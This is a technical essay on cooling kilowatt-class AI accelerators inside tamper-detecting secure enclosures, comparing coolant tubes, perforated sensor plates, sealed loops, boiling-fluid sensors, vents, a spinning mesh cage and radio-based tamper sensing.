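The two openings needed for a kilowatt total 48 mm². A sensor plate between the chip and cold plate would have to conduct the same heat over 25 cm², about fifty times that area. Doubling both the coolant's speed and its temperature rise would cut the bore to 2.8 mm, but the chip would run warmer and the coolant would need more pumping.

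### A tube straight through the wall

The simplest design runs the two tubes through holes in the sensor mesh and connects them to the cold plate. A 5.5 mm bore is wide enough for a drill, a probe or a small inspection camera, so the pessimistic argument holds if width is the only consideration.

An intruder who gets a tool inside the tube still has to cut through the tube or the cold plate to reach the secure volume. The tube is a continuous pipe from the wall to the cold plate and back, so its inner surface is part of the boundary, folded inwards. The designer can wrap each tube in its own mesh and join that to the main one. The wrapping doesn't impede cooling, because the tubes don't need to lose heat through their sides. It also takes little material, since two 30 cm lengths of tube with an outside diameter of 8 mm have a surface of about 150 cm².

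The cold plate is harder to protect. Its base has to conduct a kilowatt, which rules out a polymer film underneath. Only a millimetre or two of copper may separate its channels from the back of the chip, so an attacker who got a tool up the tube would be directly above the processor. Klum and colleagues' heat sink, which reaches through a window in the mesh, has the same weakness. The channels give some protection because they are too narrow for a tool that fits the tube, but no sensor monitors the metal there. A ceramic sensor plate under the cold plate would close this gap. However, the outer enclosure would then be a second line of defence, and the chip would need the modified package that the enclosure was supposed to avoid.

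Monitoring coolant flow is not a very promising way to detect an inserted tool. A 3 mm probe blocks 30% of the cross-section of a 5.5 mm tube and, by a standard pipe-friction estimate, adds about 1.3 kPa to the pressure drop for every 10 cm of probe in the tube. The pressure drop across a cold plate with its hoses and connectors is commonly tens of kilopascals and changes whenever a pump changes speed, so a monitor sensitive enough to notice the probe would probably raise false alarms.

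An empty tube is easier to detect than a narrowed one, and an attacker would want to empty the tube before working in it. Quick disconnects hold the liquid in on both sides, so a module stays full when a technician removes it properly. Air in the tube means either a leak or a forced valve. Leaks are common enough that the Open Compute Project has published guidance on them, *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention*. The accelerator should probably respond to air by shutting down, and disable itself permanently only if the mesh also breaks, so that a worn seal alone doesn't destroy it.

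### Bends, baffles and perforated plates

Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a defensive layer that lets liquid through, similar to the metallised foam they propose for air. The options vary widely in cost.

Bends in a coolant tube stop straight drilling and block any line of sight. A sharp right-angle bend adds about 0.5 kPa of pressure drop at 1 m/s, so six add 3 kPa, a small addition to the loop's total. Flexible tools like those used by plumbers and surgeons can still get around the corners, so a bent tube still needs a sensor.

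A porous plug, such as a block of sintered metal beads, leaves no path wide enough for any ordinary tool, but it resists the flow of coolant. By the standard formula for packed beds, a 1 cm plug of 0.2 mm beads in the original 5.5 mm bore would need about 10 bar to pass enough coolant to remove one kilowatt, more than twice the 4.4 bar that a typical liquid-cooled server tolerates. Widening the tube and plug to 3 cm slows the flow and cuts the pressure drop to about 0.08 bar. The pressure drop across two such plugs, one on each tube, is tolerable, but each plug is a 3 cm weak spot in the mesh.

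A thin plate full of small holes seems better than either. Water needs a certain total area to flow through, and splitting that area among hundreds of holes makes little difference. About 760 holes, each 0.2 mm wide, have the same total area as a 5.5 mm tube. The pressure drop through a plate 2 mm thick would be about 2.4 kPa, with a coolant viscosity of 1 mPa·s. With their centres 0.5 mm apart, the holes fill a patch 14 mm square, and the sensor traces can run in the 0.3 mm strips between them. Busby and colleagues want traces and gaps of 30 to 70 µm, so a few would fit in each strip, and anyone who widened a hole would cut them. An attacker could still pass a hair-thin wire through a hole, but would then have to guide it along the tube and into the cold plate.

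Nobody seems to have built such a plate, and it would need a coating that reliably keeps water off live traces for years. The design still weakens the claim that an opening large enough for cooling is large enough for a tool, because cooling depends on the total area of the holes, while a tool has to fit through one of them.

Dirt can clog any fine opening during operation. Yaroch and Miller, in *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, accept filters of 5 to 25 µm, depending on the cold plate. They expect metal debris in a new installation to block filters often, so they advise starting with a coarser grade, around 50 µm. They usually recommend diverting only 5 to 15% of the flow through the filter, so that a blocked filter doesn't restrict the whole loop.

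A plug or perforated plate in the main tube takes all the flow, so it acts as an unintended full-flow filter. Yaroch and Miller want full-flow filters in pairs, so that staff can change one while the other works, but staff can't change a part built into a sealed boundary. The holes should therefore be several times wider than the largest particles the upstream filter lets through, and each enclosure should have its own replaceable strainer outside the boundary. Holes of 0.2 mm would comfortably meet this condition, but some of the porous plug's gaps are only about 30 µm across, which is too narrow.

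The radio sensing that Petrie and Aarne propose for their foam works poorly in liquid. Water absorbs microwaves strongly, and its effect on them changes with temperature, so a radio sensor in a coolant tube would mostly register changes in the chip's workload. Electrical traces in a solid plate avoid this problem.

### A sealed loop inside the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's other suggestion, the closed inner loop, needs a small pump to move liquid between the cold plate and the heat exchanger at the boundary. There the heat passes through a metal wall into a second liquid from the data centre.

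The heat exchanger can be arranged in two ways that differ in security. Iceotope, a British liquid-cooling company, holds a patent on a sealed enclosure in which, by the company's summary, the internal coolant flows around a conduit carrying a separate external coolant. The conduit is convenient, but it passes through the wall, so the mesh has two holes and the conduit's metal becomes part of the boundary. Alternatively, the designer can build a flat exchanger into the wall, with the inner liquid flowing along one face and the outer liquid along the other, so that a sensor film can run unbroken between them.

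A film in that position can pass its heat over an area larger than the chip, because pumped liquid can carry the heat to a wall of almost any size. The liquid spreads a kilowatt with a 10-degree rise, whereas the solid copper plate needed about 60 degrees.

The table gives the temperature difference that this adds between the data centre's coolant and the chip's. The figures are calculated for a wall of 1,000 cm² (32 cm square), with equal flows in opposite directions, channels about 0.3 mm deep on both sides (giving a heat transfer coefficient of about 4,000 W/m²K), steel plates 0.5 mm thick and a polymer conductivity of 0.2 W/mK. They leave out the adhesive.

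| Wall between the two liquids | Extra step at 1,000 W | Extra step at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|
| One steel plate, no sensor | 5 K | 12 K |
| Two steel plates, 25 µm polyimide film between | 7 K | 16 K |
| Two steel plates, 100 µm polyimide film between | 11 K | 25 K |
| Two steel plates, 250 µm four-layer sensor between | 18 K | 42 K |

The cold plate and its joint need much of the 40 degrees available between coolant and chip. At a kilowatt, a wall with a 100 µm film is workable. At 2,300 W, a wall of this size isn't, but doubling its area or using two faces of the enclosure would halve the temperature drop across it to about 12 degrees. Colder supply water would also help. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that each degree of warmer chilled water saves about 4% of cooling energy, so each degree colder presumably uses about 4% more wherever chillers are running.

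A soldered ceramic sensor plate between chip and cold plate would use less of the allowance, about 4 degrees at 2,300 W. The sealed loop, however, works with films that manufacturers already make and needs no change to the chip's package. On these figures, heat can leave a liquid-cooled enclosure through a continuous, monitored wall, without openings, if a liquid spreads it out first.

That wall is an intruder's obvious target because it is thin and large. The film is the main countermeasure, and the pressure of the inner loop can be a second. Suppose the loop holds 200 ml and is sealed at 2 bar above the outside pressure. It needs a small gas cushion, say 10 ml at 3 bar absolute, because water expands as it warms and would otherwise burst the pipes. A 0.3 mm hole in the wall would leak about 0.85 ml a second, so within roughly an eighth of a second the loop would lose 0.1 ml and its pressure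 would fall by 1%, or 3 kPa.

This is far slower than the millisecond or so that a mesh needs, but still fast compared with the time it takes to cut a useful opening. However, a 10-degree rise in coolant temperature swells the liquid by about 0.9 ml, nine times the volume in that example, so the monitor has to correct for temperature precisely. An exchanger with bare steel plates and no film would depend entirely on this signal, which is a reason to accept the extra degrees that the film adds.

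Sealed liquid-cooled servers show that liquid can carry the heat out. Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* describes a closed chassis partly filled with an electrically insulating liquid. Pumps direct the liquid onto the hot components, and a heat exchanger inside the chassis passes the heat to a separate water loop, which has one inlet pipe and one outlet pipe. Iceotope's data sheet *KUL AI GIGABYTE G293* (2025) covers a server that holds up to eight NVIDIA H100 cards, draws at most 4.3 kW and takes 9 litres of coolant a minute. At maximum power, the coolant would warm by about 7°C. The data sheet limits the incoming coolant to 40°C, whereas 45°C is possible according to the newer article.

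Even if all 4.3 kW came from the eight cards, each would produce less than 540 W. The server shows that several kilowatts can leave a sealed box, but it is weak evidence about cooling a 2,300 W chip. It isn't a secure enclosure either. The hoses detach, network and USB ports sit on the front panel, and Iceotope makes no claim about tampering. The lid is encouragingly large, at 121 by 53 cm. If a designer built a flat heat exchanger with a 100 µm sensor film into a lid that size, 4.3 kW would cross it with an additional temperature drop of about 7 degrees.

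Some cases sealed for reasons other than security handle similar power. CHIME, a Canadian radio telescope, processes its signals on GPUs inside heavy shielding that blocks radio interference. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) explains that air cooling would have required moving large volumes of air through the shielding. Each rack instead has its own sealed loop, which transfers heat to the primary coolant through an exchanger. An enclosure's walls can also serve as the exchanger. Meggitt Defense's *Advanced Thermal Enclosure Assembly* advertises a military enclosure whose liquid-cooled sidewalls remove 1 to 5 kW from eleven circuit cards. Tufty and Shafer (2021), in *Liquid submersion cooled electronic systems*, patented an enclosure that itself cools the liquid around submerged electronics.

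A designer of a secure enclosure could easily overlook heat from components that liquid doesn't cool. CHIME's cold plates cool only the processors, so each computer needs a radiator at the front to take heat out of the air circulating inside the enclosure. In a sealed casing, every voltage regulator and memory chip without a liquid path would slowly heat the trapped air. Rubin systems are easier in this respect because NVIDIA cools every component with liquid and uses no fans.

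Sealing everything in reduces reliability. The pump needs little power, since pushing 1.4 litres a minute against 50 kPa takes 1.2 W before losses, but it is a moving part that nobody can replace without setting off the tamper response. Iceotope fits two pumps. The liquid can't be topped up or tested either, although the Open Compute Project calls for regular checks of coolant quality. Yaroch and Miller point out that a closed loop admits very little oxygen or dirt, which should slow corrosion. An insulating liquid would protect the electronics if a joint leaked, though it carries less heat per litre than water.

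### A boiling fluid as the sensor

In a sealed vessel that contains only a pure liquid and its vapour, the temperature determines the pressure as long as both are present and in equilibrium. The graph of pressure against temperature is called the saturation line, and readings from the vessel must lie on it.

Campbell and colleagues use this as a tamper sensor. Their IBM patent, US 9,904,811, is the one in which an insulating liquid boils at the chip and condenses on the inner wall of the enclosure. A detector inside the secure volume measures the fluid's temperature, *T*, and pressure, *P*. It looks up the pressure that the saturation line gives for that temperature, *f(T)*, and calculates the residual:

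r = f(T) − P

If the residual exceeds a preset threshold, the detector reports an intrusion, and the device can erase its keys or disable itself. The reasoning is that a break-in lets fluid escape and air enter, so the mixture no longer behaves like the pure fluid. Air left inside during manufacturing would have the same effect, so the manufacturer has to pump nearly all of it out before filling, down to less than a thousandth of an atmosphere in the patent's example.

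The test, as Campbell and colleagues write it, would miss air leaking in, one of the cases it is meant to catch. Such a leak raises the pressure above the line, which makes *r* negative, so *r* never exceeds the positive threshold. A working detector would have to respond to deviations in both directions, which is an easy correction.

They give no value for the threshold, but the fluid's properties suggest how low it could be. Novec 7000, one of four fluids they name, has a vapour pressure of about 2.2 bar at 60°C, which rises by about 7 kPa with each further degree. A one-degree error in the temperature sensor therefore makes the pressure appear 7 kPa off the fluid's vapour-pressure curve. In an enclosure with a litre of vapour space, about 70 ml of outside air would have to enter to cause the same deviation.

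A more serious problem is that a leaking vessel can stay on the saturation line, although Campbell and colleagues hold that any intrusion must disturb the relationship between temperature and pressure. At 60°C the fluid is well above atmospheric pressure, so vapour flows out and no air comes in. Some of the liquid boils to replace the lost vapour, and temperature and pressure move along the line together. A 0.3 mm hole above the liquid would release less than 0.1 g of vapour a second, removing about 10 W of heat, which is hardly noticeable beside a chip producing 1,000 W. The readings would clearly leave the line only after most of the liquid had gone, which would take hours if the enclosure held a kilogram or more.

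The patent's ambient-temperature check partly covers this case. A second sensor measures the temperature outside the enclosure, and the detector raises the alarm if the fluid is no warmer than the outside, after allowing for sensor error. Escaping fluid cools what remains, so a leaking package should end up colder than the room if the device is switched off. But a running chip keeps the fluid hot whether or not there is a leak. The check could also cause a false alarm when someone moves an intact enclosure from a cold lorry into a warm building, because the fluid would stay colder than the room for some time.

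A fluid that boils at about 60°C at normal pressure would help more. If the condenser kept it at 50°C, the vessel would stay about a third of an atmosphere below the outside pressure, and any hole would let air in. Through a 0.3 mm hole, the pressure in a litre of vapour would rise by about 1 kPa a second, and the detector would register the leak within two or three seconds if it allowed for a one-degree error. The lower pressure also eases the mechanical design. Novec 7000 at 60°C would push on a flat 1,000 cm² wall with a force of more than a tonne, and the other three fluids have still higher vapour pressures.

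A few seconds is slow, so the saturation line can only supplement a mesh. Campbell and colleagues mostly present it that way, with mesh sensors lining the enclosure and the fluid as another means of detection. The design is described in a patent, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

In one variant, a tube carries the vapour out of the secure volume to an external condenser, cooled by air or liquid, and a second tube returns the liquid. The heat no longer has to cross the sensor film, which is a great advantage at a kilowatt, but the enclosure again needs openings. With Novec 7000 at 60°C, a kilowatt boils off about 7 g a second. Even at 10 m/s, the vapour needs a bore of about 7 mm, wider than the tube for water, while the returning liquid fits through 3 mm. Campbell and colleagues expect the pressure reading to reveal anyone who comes in through a tube. Because the pressure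 sensor is the least reliable and the vapour tube is the largest opening, the tubes would also need the mesh sleeves and perforated plates described above.

Whether boiling can cool a kilowatt chip depends on the surface. If the heat per square centimetre is too high, a film of vapour forms over the chip and keeps the liquid away, and the temperature jumps. For a plain surface in a fluid like Novec 7000, the standard formula gives a limit of a little over 20 W/cm². A kilowatt spread over 25 cm² is 40 W/cm². An accelerator immersed as the patent describes would therefore need a finned or porous boiling plate, with perhaps 50 cm² of wetted surface for a kilowatt and more than 100 cm² for 2,300 W.

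Commercial two-phase cooling avoids this limit by boiling the fluid inside a cold plate. *Novel Liquid-Cooled Rack Integrates NVIDIA HGX B300 Platform* (Atwell, 2025) describes an ASRock Rack server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs and a waterless cooling system from ZutaCore. *ASRock's Liquid-Cooled NVIDIA HGX B300 Server Doesn't Use Any Water* (Killian, 2025) reports that the insulating fluid vaporises at the chip and condenses in a closed loop, and that a rack can hold eight of these servers. Blackwell chips draw 1,000 W or more, so boiling fluid in a closed loop can cool kilowatt-class accelerators. The server's casing is not meant to resist an attacker, and the fluid is only a coolant. But if the condenser were built into a sensor-lined wall and gravity returned the inner liquid, that liquid would need no pump.

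### Attacks through the coolant supply

An owner who wants to defeat the enclosure controls the data centre's water, and can use it to interfere with the chip without bringing a tool near the boundary. Every design above is vulnerable to this, some more than others.

The crudest attack is to stop the flow, perhaps to overheat the tamper monitor before it can respond. A half-kilogram copper cold plate with a little water in it warms by 2 or 3 degrees a second if the chip keeps producing a kilowatt, so the chip has to cut its power within seconds, as modern GPUs do. The countermeasures are to place the monitor and its battery away from the chip, and to make sure the response still works at the highest temperature an attacker could cause before the chip cuts its power. FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certification already requires something similar. According to Campbell and colleagues, a module must either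 detect abnormal temperatures and voltages and erase its secrets, or pass tests showing that such conditions can't compromise it.

Stopped flow shouldn't trigger the irreversible response by itself, because pumps also fail for ordinary reasons. One coolant distribution unit may serve several racks, so a single fault could then permanently disable every accelerator on the loop. Extra liquid slows the warming after flow stops. The Iceotope server holds up to 27 litres, which would take nearly two minutes to warm by 10 degrees at 4.3 kW.

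An attacker who chills the coolant may have longer to recover secrets after the power goes off, because memory chips lose their contents more slowly when cold. Yaroch and Miller list a freezing point of −13 to −10°C for the ordinary 25% glycol coolant, so going colder requires a different liquid. The enclosure should have both a minimum and a maximum temperature limit, and should overwrite its secrets instead of relying on them to fade.

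The sealed loop defends better than the open tube against an attacker who chills the coolant, because its pump is inside the boundary and under the enclosure's control. If the wall becomes unusually cold, the monitor can stop the pump and largely cut the thermal connection between the attacker's coolant and the chip. An open tube runs straight to the cold plate, so the attacker's liquid flows a millimetre or two from the processor whatever the monitor does.

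The attacker could also replace the coolant with something corrosive or abrasive. The Open Compute Project warns that incompatible liquids and metals lead to corrosion even without sabotage, and a hostile owner might have months. In the open-tube designs, the liquid would attack the cold plate from inside, directly above the chip, so the sensor has to lie between the cold plate and the chip. In the sealed designs, the liquid touches only the outer plate of the exchanger. Making that plate from a corrosion-resistant metal such as titanium would slow the attack, and any liquid that got through would reach the sensor film before the inner loop.

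## Moving air through a sensor-covered wall

Many accelerators run in data centres that have no liquid pipework. Manufacturers sell air-cooled servers with Blackwell GPUs, although Rubin racks have no fans. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with either air or liquid cooling. Air cooling is harder to accommodate because air carries so little heat that the openings have to be large, and because it normally flows over the electronics themselves, whereas water stays inside a pipe.

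### How large the openings have to be

The airflow a chip needs depends on its power and on how much the air may warm. If the air warms by 15 degrees, a typical figure for servers, cooling a 1 kW chip takes about 0.055 m³ of air a second, or 117 cubic feet a minute. At 5 m/s, that flow needs an inlet of 110 cm², about 10.5 cm square, and an outlet of the same size. Each opening has about 460 times the area of the 5.5 mm water pipe that would cool the same chip. A 2,300 W chip needs 0.127 m³ a second and openings of about 250 cm². Doubling the air speed would halve these areas but quadruple the pressure the fans have to supply.

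A hand fits through a hole 10 cm square, so a plain grille is exactly the opening that the impossibility argument has in mind.

An air-cooled enclosure can also release heat without any openings if a pumped liquid carries the heat to a wall with fins on the outside. Suppose the wall measures 1,000 cm² and contains a 100 µm polyimide sensor film. Fins 3 cm tall and 3 mm apart would give it about 2 m² of outer surface. With heat transfer coefficients of 40 W/m²K on the air side and 4,000 W/m²K on the liquid side, the liquid would run about 28 degrees warmer than the incoming air at 1,000 W. In a room at 30°C, the liquid would be 27 degrees below the assumed chip limit of 85°C, which is a workable margin for the temperature rise across the cold plate and its joint with the chip. At 2,300 W, the liquid would reach about 94°C, so the wall would have to be two or three times larger.

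An air-cooled enclosure can therefore also shed a kilowatt of heat without openings, but it needs a sealed liquid loop, a pump that nobody can service and a bulky finned wall. Letting the air in would be cheaper and would suit existing servers, provided the openings can keep tools out.

### What certification asks of a vent

The US standard, FIPS 140-2, allows vents, but from Level 3 upwards it requires that ventilation holes or slits prevent undetected probing of the interior, for example with "at least one 90 degree bend or obstruction with a substantial blocking material". NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003) has a separate item on fans and vents at Level 2, which covers both probing and how much an observer can see through the holes.

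A bend alone protects an air passage from flexible tools no better than it protects a coolant tube. The rule covers only "undetected" probing, so a designer could also satisfy it with a sensor that detects the probe.

Level 4 keeps the vent rule and adds an envelope that detects cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving. Sliding a tool through an existing vent involves none of these, so the vent rule would still be the main protection against it. For plug-in cards, the standard's examples of an envelope are mostly meshes and brittle circuits. For complete boxes, it also accepts switches on the covers and ultrasonic, infrared or microwave motion detectors. An enclosure around a whole server could therefore qualify for Level 4 with sensors that monitor the space inside, at least according to the standard's wording.

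The successor, FIPS 140-3, which NIST published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. An overview by the testing company atsec (2019) lists protection from direct probing at Level 3 and a tamper detection and response envelope at Level 4. AMD's *Physical Security* also mentions probing through openings, and describes Level 4 as extending detection and response to the entire enclosure. So the substance of the vent rule has survived, though the example of a bend may not have. The international standard is now in its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), so a designer would have to check the clause in whichever edition the certifier applies.

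All these rules protect secret keys, so an enclosure could satisfy them and still leave the processor exposed.

### A ventilated HSM in service

Thales' Luna, a rack-mounted HSM appliance, has fans that blow air through its chassis. According to Thales' *System Behavior with Hardware Tamper Events*, removing the lid or opening the fan bay counts as tampering. A mesh air filter sits in front of the fans, outside the monitored panel, so staff can remove and clean it without triggering a tamper event. Thales encourages this in dusty rooms but discourages replacing a fan unless it is probably faulty.

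Both triggers respond to a panel opening, so a thin tool passed between the fan blades would set off neither. Protection would then depend on the defenses built into the HSM inside the chassis.

The Luna's tamper response is much milder than the response of IBM's cards. A tamper event destroys a key that encrypts everything on the HSM, and the system stops responding for about ten minutes unless someone restarts it. After the restart, the HSM can rebuild the key from two stored parts. Once the security officer clears the alarm, the old contents are available again.

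Thales can put a tamper switch on a part that wears out because a false alarm requires only a restart. If an enclosure permanently disables an expensive accelerator when it detects tampering, changing a fan must not trigger that response. The fans therefore have to sit outside the boundary, where a technician can reach them, and the air has to cross the wall through something with no moving parts.

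### Bends, honeycombs and perforated plates

The table compares several ways of filling the opening. The pressure drops are calculated from standard flow formulas for one opening with 110 cm² of free area and air at 5 m/s, and include entry and exit losses. The foam figure also assumes typical published coefficients for open-cell aluminium foam.

| Filling | Assumed geometry | Pressure drop | Weak point |
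|---|---|---|---|
| None | One hole, 10.5 cm square | 20 Pa | A hand fits through |
| Bent slots | 5 mm slots, four right-angle bends | 100 Pa | Flexible tools |
| Honeycomb panel | 3 mm cells, 12 mm deep | 35 Pa | Straight line of sight |
| Perforated sensor plate | 0.5 mm holes, 2 mm thick | 60 Pa | Hair-thin wire, dust |
| Metal foam | 2 cm thick, 10 pores per inch | 170 Pa | Fine flexible wire, dust |

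A strong server fan can supply several hundred pascals, but the heat sink needs much of that. If the pressure drops by 100 Pa at each of the two openings, pushing the air through them takes about 11 W, or perhaps 33 W of electricity with an ordinary fan. That is 3% of the chip's power, which is acceptable.

Bends add little pressure drop because air is light. But the channel has to keep its full cross-sectional area around each corner, and a bent channel 10 cm wide would still admit an arm. Splitting the channel into 5 mm slots keeps an arm out but requires 220 cm of total slot length per opening. The plates between the slots don't have to conduct heat, so ordinary sensor film can cover them, though a thin tool that follows a slot may never touch the film.

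Honeycomb panels are blocks of thin-walled metal tubes. Makers of shielded cabinets use them to let air through while stopping radio waves. On their own they make poor barriers, because a 3 mm tool can pass straight through any cell. Two panels with their cells tilted in opposite directions would block that path, but pushing air through them would take about twice the pressure. Shielding is the better reason to use the panels, because it makes radio sensing inside the enclosure more practical.

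Of the liquid-cooling designs, the perforated plate adapts best to air. About 56,000 holes, each 0.5 mm in diameter, provide the required 110 cm² of open area. With 0.3 mm strips between the holes for sensor traces, the plate is 19 cm square. Lint would clog the plate in most rooms, so it needs a filter outside it that staff can reach, as on the Luna.

Spreading the air over a larger area lowers the pressure drop across the foam. At 2 m/s through 275 cm², the drop falls from 170 to about 30 Pa, but the weak patch in the mesh becomes two and a half times as large. The pores are about 2.5 mm wide, so a patient attacker could perhaps work a wire through them. Petrie and Aarne therefore pair the foam with radio sensing.

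*Tamper-respondent assembly with vent structure* (Fisher, Long and colleagues, 2018), an IBM patent, describes a vent that lets the pressure inside a sealed enclosure equalise with the pressure outside, not one that moves cooling air through it. The vent is a thin, layered metal plate sandwiched between overlapping edges of the sensor. Its air passage turns by more than 90 degrees, and in one version it has dead-end branches, so a wire pushed into it is likely to get stuck.

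Such a vent handles very little air. When an aircraft climbs and its cabin pressure falls by a quarter, an enclosure holding a litre of air has to release about a third of a litre in perhaps twenty minutes. Removing a kilowatt of heat with air takes about 200,000 times that flow. The false branches would still work in a larger vent, but the sandwiched construction would not, because it has to be thin.

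The idea of cooling through a secure vent dates back to at least 1998. The patent cites a two-page disclosure from that year by Bob Simek, and its title describes a tamper-restrictive thermal ventilation system for enclosures that need both airflow and physical security.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann avoid the need for fine openings by moving the mesh. In their inertial HSM, a cage of coarse mesh spins around a stationary computer at about 1,000 revolutions a minute. Because the mesh has to sweep past every part of the computer only once per turn, the cage can consist of lengthwise strips with open gaps between them. Room air can blow through these gaps onto an ordinary heat sink. A later version could shape the cage as a fan. They argue that an air duct in a conventional HSM would need a complex and costly siphon-like construction, so commercial devices rely entirely on conduction.

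The speed comes from an estimate of what a person could survive. Someone who wanted to work on the mesh by hand would have to rotate with it. Suppose the attacker's body is centred on the axis and its surface is 10 cm out. People can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, and the design allows a safety factor of five, so the target is 100 g. Centrifugal acceleration is

a = ω² × r

where *ω* is the rate of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. With these values, the formula gives 16 turns a second, or about 1,000 a minute.

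The cage's rotation forces the attacker to use a machine. To keep a tool over the same 5 mm patch of a 10 cm cage for ten seconds, the machine would have to match the cage's speed to within 0.048 revolutions a minute, or 50 parts per million. It would then have to disable a large piece of mesh by remote control, because a probe that reaches the stationary computer can't rotate with the cage.

The attacker could try to stop the cage instead. An accelerometer on the cage detects this by measuring centrifugal acceleration, which falls to a quarter when the speed halves. Götte and Scheuermann rejected two simpler sensors because outside interference could distort the readings of a magnetic or optical speed sensor, and a sensor in the motor would register normal rotation even if someone had cut the cage loose from its shaft. In their tests, an automotive accelerometer's readings matched theory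 to within 0.5% above 300 revolutions a minute, after correction for its fixed errors. Vibration should rarely cause a false alarm, because the sensor constantly experiences around 100 g, compared with ground acceleration of about 0.3 g in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

The shaft is the weak spot because the mesh moves slowly near the axis and the hollow shaft passes through it to carry power and data cables. The prototype does not eliminate this risk, but its shaft is a 6 mm brass tube, which leaves an attacker little room. A production version could add a second, independently spinning disc or mesh inside, so that a tool inserted along the shaft would hit another moving barrier, but this would need a second monitoring circuit. The problem would be worse for an accelerator, whose cables are much thicker than those of a small computer.

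The gaps between the strips also need some protection. On a cage with a 23 cm radius, the strips move at 24 m/s, so a 5 cm gap passes any point in about two milliseconds. A hand-held tool would hit the next strip, but laser light or a fast projectile could get through. Fixed baffles inside the cage would block both, but they would add the pressure drop that the gaps were meant to avoid.

The prototype has room for only one or two Raspberry Pis, credit-card-sized computers that draw a few watts. A hobby drone motor turns the cage. A lamp shining on solar cells powers the monitoring circuit, and infrared light carries its data. The cage exceeded 1,000 revolutions a minute, but only after its makers clamped it to a workbench to control the vibration, and the power and data links kept working. The makers tested those links and the accelerometer, but they report no cooling measurements and no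 attempt to break in. They expect the design to support ten to a hundred times the computing power of a conventional HSM, based only on heat sink performance.

Moving enough air to cool a kilowatt should not be difficult. A server 45 cm wide, 76 cm deep and 9 cm high would fit in a cage with a radius of 23 cm, spinning about the server's long axis. If half of the cage's 1.1 m² curved surface were gaps, and air entered through one side and left through the other, the air would have to move at only about 0.2 m/s. As a guide to motor power, Götte and Scheuermann cite a 25 cm industrial fan that uses 6.6 W and moves 0.13 m³ of air a second in free air, which is about the flow a 2,300 W chip needs.

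The cage's shape is a problem because it would take up more than ten units of rack height, while the server takes up two. At 1,000 revolutions a minute, the strips would also experience about 260 g of acceleration at the rim.

The cage also needs more backup power than a conventional mesh, which runs for years on a small battery. The cage's motor would use an estimated 10 W, so a large laptop battery would last ten hours, and a two-day courier delivery would need five to ten such batteries. However, a technician can stop and repair the device because no resin surrounds the mesh. Götte and Scheuermann would require a cryptographic authorisation for each repair, possibly with several independent witnesses present.

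### Monitoring the space behind the wall

Radio sensing can detect a tool that has come through a vent, because the signal between two antennas in a metal box depends on everything inside that the waves bounce off. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested how small an object such a system can detect.

They drilled a grid of 2.5 mm holes in the lid of a metal case and had a robot lower needles through them. Two antennas inside measured the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. The monitor compared the strength of each measurement, *H*, with a reference, *H₀*, taken when the case was intact:

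d = 1 − 2 |H| |H₀| / (|H|² + |H₀|²)

The value *d* is 0 when the two match and approaches 1 when they differ greatly. If the signal doubles in strength at one frequency, *d* at that frequency is 0.2. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises the alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a running Dell server because its internal parts absorbed the waves, its fans moved, and its processor temperature swung by more than 20 degrees as the load changed. Staat and colleagues ran the server for ten days, alternating between idle and full load, and repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

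Before the test, the researchers recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With a laboratory instrument and a threshold that produced no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than five dollars detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

The needle could enter the server through 170 holes, and those 117 positions were the ones in the region that the antennas covered well. Most of the others led to poorly covered areas that would need more antennas. The system also detects little close to the walls. In the empty box, a needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm in, and the underside of a circuit board mounted near the floor would probably be unprotected.

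The drilled lid is a fair model of a perforated vent. Staat and colleagues note that a real attacker would have to use an existing opening or drill one, and a vented enclosure has thousands of openings. The holes in their lid had a negligible effect on the radio measurements because they are so small compared with the 3 to 14 cm wavelengths. Vent holes of that size should therefore be compatible with radio sensing.

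The same physics is a problem for Petrie and Aarne's foam. Metal foam with 2.5 mm pores acts almost like a solid wall to waves several centimetres long, so antennas at these frequencies would detect a tool only after it emerged from the inner face. Sensing the shape of the foam itself would take waves a few millimetres long. The nearest precedent seems to be a 2012 concept by Kreft and Adi, summarised by Götte and Scheuermann, in which an array of radio transceivers would measure how reflective grains are distributed through a block of resin.

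The system is also slow. The laboratory instrument took about 250 milliseconds per measurement and the cheap chips about 700, and the prototype averaged ten measurements at a time, so a decision took seconds. A mesh responds in about a millisecond. Staat and colleagues had not tried to make the system fast. They also did not test a plastic probe carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves much less than a steel needle.

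### Running fans

Fans matter more in an accelerator enclosure than in any of these tests because they have to move much more air. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a single fan in a desktop computer. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. They used much narrower radio bands than the earlier work because using 7 GHz of spectrum could breach radio regulations.

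With the fan off and a threshold that gave no false alarms, the system missed about 24% of the needles. With the fan on and the same threshold, it gave false alarms in 83% of measurements on the intact computer. Raising the threshold until the false alarms stopped made it miss 77% of the needles.

One remedy is to put a reconfigurable surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, inside the case. Each reflector can send waves back unchanged or inverted, which alters the pattern of reflections throughout the case. An algorithm searched for a setting in which the running fan barely affected the signal. With that setting and the original threshold, the system missed 20% of the needles and raised false alarms in 2.4% of measurements. A new threshold eliminated the false alarms but raised the share of missed needles to about 23%.

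The improvement is large, but the result is far from what an accelerator enclosure needs. At one measurement a second, a 2.4% false alarm rate would destroy the chip within minutes. Finding no false alarms in a few hundred measurements is also weak evidence for a device that will make millions. More bandwidth could probably reduce the 23% of needles missed, since the full 7 GHz detected every needle in the same case with the fan off.

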